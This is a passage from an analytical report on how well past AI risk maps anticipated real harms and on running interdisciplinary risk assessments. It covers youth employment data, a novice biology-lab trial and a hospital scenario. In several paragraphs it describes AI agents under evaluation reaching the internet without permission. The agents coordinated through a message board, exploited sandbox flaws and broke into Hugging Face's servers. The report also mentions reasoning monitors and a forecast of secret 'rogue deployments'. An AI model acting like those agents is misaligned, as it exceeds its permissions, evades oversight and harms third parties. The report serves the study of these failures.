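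Two more of the 2018 report's scenarios have not happened. In one, a bomb hidden in a cleaning robot kills a finance minister. In the other, criminals use flaws found by AI to infect hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people have to pay a ransom. Brundage and colleagues said that their scenarios were illustrations rather than definitive forecasts, and that some might prove impossible within five years. That is a fair defence, but it applies to their successes too, so automated hacking can count as a correct forecast only if the cleaning robot counts as a wrong one.

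### The four cases side by side

In this table, "mechanism" means a map described how the harm would happen, and "general" means it named only the kind of harm. The last column shows how each map warned about a danger that mostly did not appear in 2024.

| Map | Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Spying campaign, 2025 | Chatbots and mental harm | Election disinformation, 2024 (mostly a false alarm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
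| Brundage and colleagues (2018) | Missed | Mechanism | Missed | Mechanism, no date |
| Shevlane and colleagues (2023) | Mechanism, in part | Mechanism | Missed | General, no date |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's first frameworks (2023) | General | General | Missed | General, OpenAI only |
| MIT AI Risk Repository, first version (2024) | General | Mechanism | Mechanism for self-harm, general for delusions | Mechanism, too late for most of the year |

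Each of the three real harms appeared in at least one map, but only the Repository listed all three, because it included almost everything, from AI welfare to pollution. It gave no likelihoods. A company that read it in August 2024 would have found the danger to people in crisis among 777 risks, with no sign that this one would soon lead to court cases.

In every case, the assessment missed the harm because its scope excluded it, for example by covering only deliberate attacks or only catastrophes. Those limits were sensible for each document, but they become dangerous when a reader treats one document as a complete map of AI risks.

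### Warnings that people had and did not use

People can also fail to act on a correct warning, and a better map would not help then. This happened several times in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI could have noticed or did notice |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Staff on call traced it to the agents and let the evaluation continue |
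| 4 and 5 July | The agents' activity brought down the shared service, and OpenAI opened a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI had rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, and resumed the tests. The agents set up a new board |
| 11 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers |
| 19 July | An alert led to the investigation that uncovered the attack |

The leaders who handled the incident in early July did not know what the other team had seen in May. They treated it as an ordinary security fault when they repaired the service, and did not realise that agents had been working together. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

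OpenAI also had monitors that might have stopped the attack. They read a model's written reasoning as it works and flag suspicious plans. OpenAI used them on many of its training runs, but not on these evaluations. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The attack looks more like a failure to act than a failure to foresee, although some of what happened was not foreseen. The agents used previously unknown flaws in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that OpenAI had tested. But following the advice from 2023 did not require knowing about those flaws. A developer that monitors every test and stops it at the first unexplained internet access is protected against many unknown flaws.

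The same distinction applies to chatbots. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. It later explained that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had released the update anyway because its standard tests and a trial with users looked good. It had no specific test for flattery, so it gave the testers' unease less weight than those results.

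Outsiders' warnings may be even easier to ignore. Wintle and colleagues suspect that decision-makers are less likely to follow up a horizon scan they did not ask for, and note that it can be unclear who should turn its findings into policy. They were writing about conservation, but an outside researcher who emails a warning to an AI company would recognise the problem. An organisation that wants to use a risk map needs to name a person who must respond to each entry and who has the authority to stop a test.

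### A longer record from conservation

Maps of AI risk are too recent to have a long track record, but conservation scientists have one from the annual global horizon scan they began in 2009. In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland and colleagues (2019) reviewed the 15 issues in that first scan. Five had come to have widespread effects. One of these was microplastic pollution, which few people outside the field had heard of in 2009. Six issues had had moderate effects, and the other four had had little effect or had not yet emerged.

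So after ten years, about three quarters of the issues had mattered to some degree, and one third had mattered a lot. This is encouraging for a method that deliberately looks for weak evidence. A hospital association that ran a similar scan of AI in emergency care might expect several of its 15 issues to matter little, which would not mean the scan had failed.

Similar scans may do worse for AI. The effects of microplastics build up slowly and nobody is trying to hide them, whereas an AI developer may release several new models in a year and attackers adapt to whatever defenders do. The review was also partly a judgement of Sutherland's own work, since he led both it and the original scan. And because it started from the 15 listed issues, it cannot show how many important ones the scan missed. Finding those would require listing the main conservation problems of 2019 and looking for each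 in the 2009 scan.

### Hindsight and the small number of cases

People who know how events turned out tend to think the outcome was easy to predict. Baruch Fischhoff showed this in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than those who were not, even though he had asked them to judge from the account alone.

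The same bias affects anyone who reads the 2023 paper today. The sentence about harms during evaluation stands out because of what happened at Hugging Face. In 2023, those harms were the last of four hazards listed near the end of a long paper, and the most ordinary example was distress to hired workers. A reader could reasonably have paid more attention to the first three, such as the danger that publishing test results might help someone build a weapon.

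The alert of 27 June is also hard to judge in hindsight, because Axios' account does not give the number of similar alerts OpenAI's staff received that turned out to be harmless. Letting the evaluation continue was a serious mistake if there were only two that month, but if there were 200 (an invented figure), stopping an evaluation for each would have stopped nearly all testing. OpenAI's claim about its monitors also benefits from hindsight. It improved its monitoring methods during the investigation by looking for the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, so the system it had in early July might have caught less.

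To reduce the bias, researchers could mix real incidents with invented ones that sound just as plausible, and ask graders who don't know which are real whether each was named in a 2023 map. If graders found the invented incidents in the map as often as the real ones, its apparent success would come from vague wording.

Four cases are also very few. If the maps together named only 37% of all serious harms from AI, they would still have about a 5% chance of naming all three of the real harms here (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so three out of three is compatible with a fairly poor record. Even this calculation is generous to the maps, because it treats the cases as a random sample, when they were included because they became famous. People may also be quicker to notice a harm that somebody has already described. A slow loss of skill among nurses could be under way now without appearing in a test like this.

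The count of false alarms is just as incomplete. The disinformation wave is on the list because so many people talked about it, but nobody records all the warnings about AI that came to nothing. A proper test would follow every entry in one old map, including the dull ones, for a fixed number of years, as the conservation scientists did. The Repository's dated versions make this possible for AI, if someone decides in advance what would count as each risk having occurred.

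Individual researchers can help by making claims that others can check. In August 2026 Cotra wrote that by February 2027 the most advanced agents would probably be able to establish a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of AI agents that keeps running secretly inside an AI company. She did not specify a test for this capability, and if nobody agrees on one before then, her supporters and critics may both claim to have been right.

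## What economists, security specialists and policy experts change in an assessment

AI researchers can test what a model does, but specialists in other fields often know more about the other steps that lead to harm. A harm that appears after AI arrives may have another cause, so economists compare events with what would have happened anyway. They also ask how many firms actually use AI and what those firms gain from it. An attack that looks easy in theory may fail in practice, and security specialists know what holds real attackers back, such as the need to win a ransomware group's trust before working with it. Policy experts know who has the power to act and how long action would take.

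An assessment that includes economists, security specialists and policy experts looks for a wider range of risks. Mediafax summarises a WIRED article in which Steph Guerra, a biologist at the research organisation RAND, worries about dangerous pathogens, while Sayash Kapoor expects cyberattackers to gain a temporary advantage. John DeNero, who teaches at Berkeley, sees students turning to AI before trying to solve a problem themselves. He fears that a generation could lack basic academic knowledge if education takes ten years to adapt, a risk that a panel of biologists would probably have missed.

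It is harder to tell whether specialists also change the conclusions. The cleanest test would be to give the same risk to a mixed team and several single-field teams, then compare their assessments. Without such a test, the best evidence comes from two cases, one on jobs and one on biology, in which an outside comparison changed the interpretation of a striking result.

### A gap of 19% is not a fall of 19%

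*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study, ranked occupations by how far language models could do their tasks and divided the ranking into five groups. It used records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. According to Mediafax, the campaigner Natalie Foster cited the study as finding that employment of Americans that age in exposed jobs had fallen 19% since 2022. The 19% is how far employment in the exposed groups fell short of what it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022).

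The 19% therefore depends on the assumption that, without AI, both kinds of job would have grown equally fast. Nobody can observe whether they would have, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal. They found no widespread job losses and no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, so it would not appear in a count of layoffs.

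They also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and adjusted for other differences between them.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 (statistically compatible with no gap) |

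Adjusting for education halves the gap, but economists can interpret this in two ways. The pandemic may have left graduates with weaker skills, in which case the adjustment correctly removes a cause unrelated to AI. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect.

The gap between 2022 and 2024 is also much larger in ADP's payroll records, at 13.2 percentage points, than in a national government survey, at 2.2 points. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. But in education, health and public administration, the payroll data show exposed jobs for young people growing more slowly, by 7.4 points, while the survey shows them growing faster, by 24.5 points. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the difference between the sources.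 Still, a hospital that applied the 19% figure to its own staff could get even the direction of the gap wrong.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that remote work explains the decline in junior hiring better than AI does. A junior who works from home is harder to supervise and learns more slowly, so a firm may prefer someone experienced. Researchers have difficulty separating the two effects because AI and remote work affect largely the same jobs. Software developers rank near the top for exposure to both, and janitors rank near the bottom. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical.

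Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analysed exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires in jobs with high exposure, compared with jobs with low exposure. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became too small to detect.

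Jobs exposed to only AI or only remote work can help separate their effects. AI can do much of what bank tellers and receptionists do, for example, but they can't easily work from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among jobs people can't do remotely, those more exposed to AI also had slower growth in young workers, which remote work alone does not explain. They then followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. Since the method was nearly the same, the disagreement probably comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job adverts, and judged who was junior by position. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the payrolls of American firms, with large firms overrepresented, and judged by age.

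An exposure score also doesn't show whether a firm uses AI or lets people work from home. Lambert and Schindler checked this for remote work and found that firms and regions that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't make the same check for AI because firms are anonymous in ADP's data. They did find the steepest declines in the states where people used Anthropic's Claude most, which is much rougher evidence.

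Adoption rates are another reason to doubt that AI started the decline. Employ America's *Don’t Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* notes that 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, when graduates' prospects had already been worsening for years. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT was released. Economists at the New York Fed found that youth unemployment began to rise before AI spread rapidly, and that remote work contributed to the rise.

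*You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, used administrative records and found that in the industries and states most exposed to AI, hiring of people aged 22 to 24 fell as soon as ChatGPT appeared. Their employment there declined by 12% over ten quarters. Such a quick fall is hard to attribute to AI use, since few firms were using the technology yet. Some may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do.

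AI fits the most recent figures better than remote work does. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, years after the move to remote work. Lambert and Schindler, whose data end in 2025, do not rule out strong effects from AI. The economist Jed Kolko, quoted in 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*, calls the research "collectively inconclusive". AI has probably contributed to the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

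### Why unemployment can stay flat

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a study by Fairlie and Wu that found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. That study and the one that found the 19% gap count different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

Of every 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in the payroll data, about 570 had jobs in the two groups most exposed to AI in November 2022. An 11% fall reduces that number to 507, while a 10% rise takes the number in other jobs from 430 to 473. The total is then 980, only 2% lower than before. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a warehouse job adds to the gap between more and less exposed jobs without being unemployed. An assessor would therefore find little harm by measuring unemployment, but could find a great deal by measuring access to skilled first jobs.

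Rost and Stephany instead asked managers at 1,435 German firms what they would do if they had a lasting need for extra capacity. They told each manager, at random, either that the work was standardised or that it needed judgement and knowledge of the context. When the work needed judgement, managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a junior was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale. Because the assignment was random, remote work can't explain the difference. But the managers described only their intentions, and they may act differently when they have a real vacancy.

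If firms give the simple tasks to AI, juniors lose the work they used to learn from, and other professions could lose skills in the same way as triage nurses.

Lambert and Schindler think better management could solve much of the problem if the main cause is remote work, but that more drastic policies would be needed if it is AI. A policy expert can look for measures that would help in either case, such as paying hospitals to train junior nurses. Suppose economists need three years to agree on the cause, and training a nurse takes four. A health ministry that waited for them to agree would get its first extra nurses after seven years, rather than the four it would take if it acted now.

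### Economists and AI specialists on growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* found much less disagreement between economists and the people who build AI than many expect. People often assume that economists will be cautious about AI and that its builders will predict upheaval. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 leading economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and AI policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers helped run it.

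The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US economic growth of 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predicted 2.0% for the medium run. After five years, the economy would be about 2.5% larger at the higher rate than at the lower one, which is a large sum but not a transformation of the economy. The median respondents also expected only a small fall in the share of people working or looking for work, about what an ageing population would cause anyway.

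On these questions, replacing the economists with AI specialists would barely have changed the median forecast, though individuals within each group may still disagree widely. The experts predicted substantial economic effects in the survey's "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Two people can therefore agree about the economics and still give different forecasts because one expects AI to improve faster. A joint assessment would do well to have AI researchers estimate how soon such systems will arrive and economists estimate their economic effects.

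### 153 novices in a laboratory

Language models beat experts on some written tests of biology, which suggests that they could help a beginner do dangerous work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the skills needed to produce a virus.

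In the group with AI, 5.2% (four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the group without AI. This difference is too small to show whether AI helped or hindered. Without the comparison group, the 5.2% could have been misread as the share of beginners who succeed because of AI.

The participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further before they failed. In an analysis they added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), so AI could have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. So few people succeeded that the trial was also too small to reliably detect even a large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only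 a 36% chance of detecting it.

Hong and colleagues estimate an uplift of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, again with a wide interval. A risk modeller might instead multiply the uplift of 1.4 across the three tasks and get 2.7, about twice as high. Multiplying is wrong here because success on one task is not independent of success on the next, since a careful person is likely to do well on both. A biologist or statistician who knew the trial could catch this mistake.

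Specialists' forecasts were a poor substitute for the experiment. Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of participants would succeed with AI and 12% without it, greatly underestimating how hard the work is for a beginner. Even participants with AI rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

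A security specialist would ask which kind of attacker the participants resembled. Hong and colleagues gave them an equipped laboratory and did not require them to obtain materials, so a real beginner would face further obstacles. But a real group might include someone with training, who could notice when the model was wrong. The trial provides little evidence about that group, and none about the well-funded teams covered by Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons.

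The trial's age also limits what it shows now. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Models have improved a lot since then, and people have more practice in using them. Four in ten participants with AI never showed the models a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The later tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 used a much stronger model but mostly examined planning, so they can't show what happens in the lab either. Repeating the trial with current models would be more useful than another round of expert forecasts.

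### How to run a joint assessment

Suppose a hospital association fears that triage nurses will lose their skills by relying on AI, and that a cyberattack will then disable the model. The association could bring the specialists together in six steps.

1. Agree on one scenario and one measure of harm. The association chooses a three-day outage across ten emergency departments at some point in the next five years. It counts the extra patients whom nurses would rank as less urgent than they are, compared with the same outage today.
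2. Divide the scenario into links, and give each link to the people who have evidence about it. An AI researcher may have views about nurses' careers, but a labour economist has records.
3. Collect the estimates separately, with reasons, before anyone meets, as in a Delphi study.
4. Discuss the largest differences, and find out whether people disagree about facts or have read the question differently.
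5. Record any disagreement that remains, including its effect on the result.
6. Set a date for revision, and name events that would bring it forward, such as a major attack on a hospital or a new triage model.

The table shows how the association might fill in the links. All its figures are invented.

| Link | Who estimates it | Evidence they would use | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack disables the model for three days | Security specialists | Past attacks on hospitals and recovery times | 20% within five years |
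| Nurses who are out of practice misjudge more patients | Triage nurses and physicians | Drills without AI, using past cases | 180 extra out of 3,000 patients |
| Some skill would have disappeared anyway | Labour economists | Retirement and hiring at hospitals without AI | One third of the loss |
| Someone could prevent the loss | Policy experts | The licensing body's powers and timetable | Compulsory yearly drills, from 2028 at the earliest |

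The expected harm is 20% of 180, or 36 patients. Including the economists' link reduces the number attributed to AI to 24. The expected total is still 36, and the drills would help these patients whatever caused the nurses to lose their skill.

Suppose one security specialist puts the chance of such an outage at 5%, because she thinks most of the hospitals could restore the model within a day. Her figure would cut the expected harm from 36 patients to nine. If the report gave only an average of the specialists' estimates, readers would not learn how heavily the answer depends on recovery times. With her dissent on record, the association can test how long recovery takes.

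Revisions need a written record too. The first version of the Stanford study, in 2025, led with a decline of 13%, and the 2026 version leads with 19%, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues changed their headline measure between the two. By the measure they now use, the gap grew by four points, from 15% to 19%. They state this in the paper. Without that note, a reader could easily conclude that it had grown by six.

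Criticism can also change an assessment between versions. 6abc reported that the Stanford researchers published a follow-up in February 2026 that took interest rates into account. They kept their finding about AI in some vulnerable fields, but widened the period in which its effects might have begun from 2022 to 2022–2024. The wider range matters to a policy expert who wants to know which law or product came first.

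### Secrecy, money and access

Some evidence is too private or too dangerous to publish, such as a worker's salary or a model's exact advice on a weapon. Jackson and colleagues call for "tiered disclosure", in which different readers see different amounts of the evidence. In a biological assessment, the public might get the conclusion, the size of the uplift and the main assumptions. Vetted specialists could read the full method, and only a few people would see the hazardous details.

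Both cases above used something like this. Hong and colleagues asked a board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security to judge the risks of publishing, and the board authorised the paper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't release ADP's records, but they publish results for each occupation every month and offer their code on request. Outsiders can therefore check the calculations, but not whether ADP's records are accurate. A middle tier, in which a rival team could work with the records under supervision, would allow more checking. Lambert and Schindler had already shared their remote-work data with the Stanford team, which made it possible to compare the two studies.

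Funding can influence an assessment without anyone falsifying a number. ADP supplied the Stanford team's data and also funds their laboratory. ADP may review the paper, but only to protect confidential information. In the biology trial, two funders each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, which has an interest in how dangerous AI looks. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

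Disclosing such links is a start, and the trial's design also gives some protection. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began, so a funder who disliked the finding could not easily have persuaded them to change the measure afterwards. The people who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI. Readers can also see that the estimate of 1.4 was added later, and give it less weight.

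Getting access to models is the obstacle outsiders can do least about. The biology trial used models without the filters that block dangerous requests. With the public versions, it might have measured the filters instead of the knowledge the models contained. Timing is another obstacle, because developers have already begun to replace the models by the time even a fast study is published. The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February.

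In September 2026 AI companies pledged to accept external auditors and embedded evaluators, who would work inside the companies. Embedded evaluators could begin before a release, whereas the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack arrived only after it was over. They might also see failed safeguards and internal incidents that never appear in a system card.

The independence of evaluators working inside a company depends on who pays them and can dismiss them, which models and records they may examine, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. They also need expertise beyond AI, because a team of only AI researchers could confirm that a model gives accurate advice on a pathogen and still be unable to judge whether anyone could use that advice. Evaluators would need to be able to report hazardous findings to a government body without the company's permission, and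 that body would need the power to delay a release.
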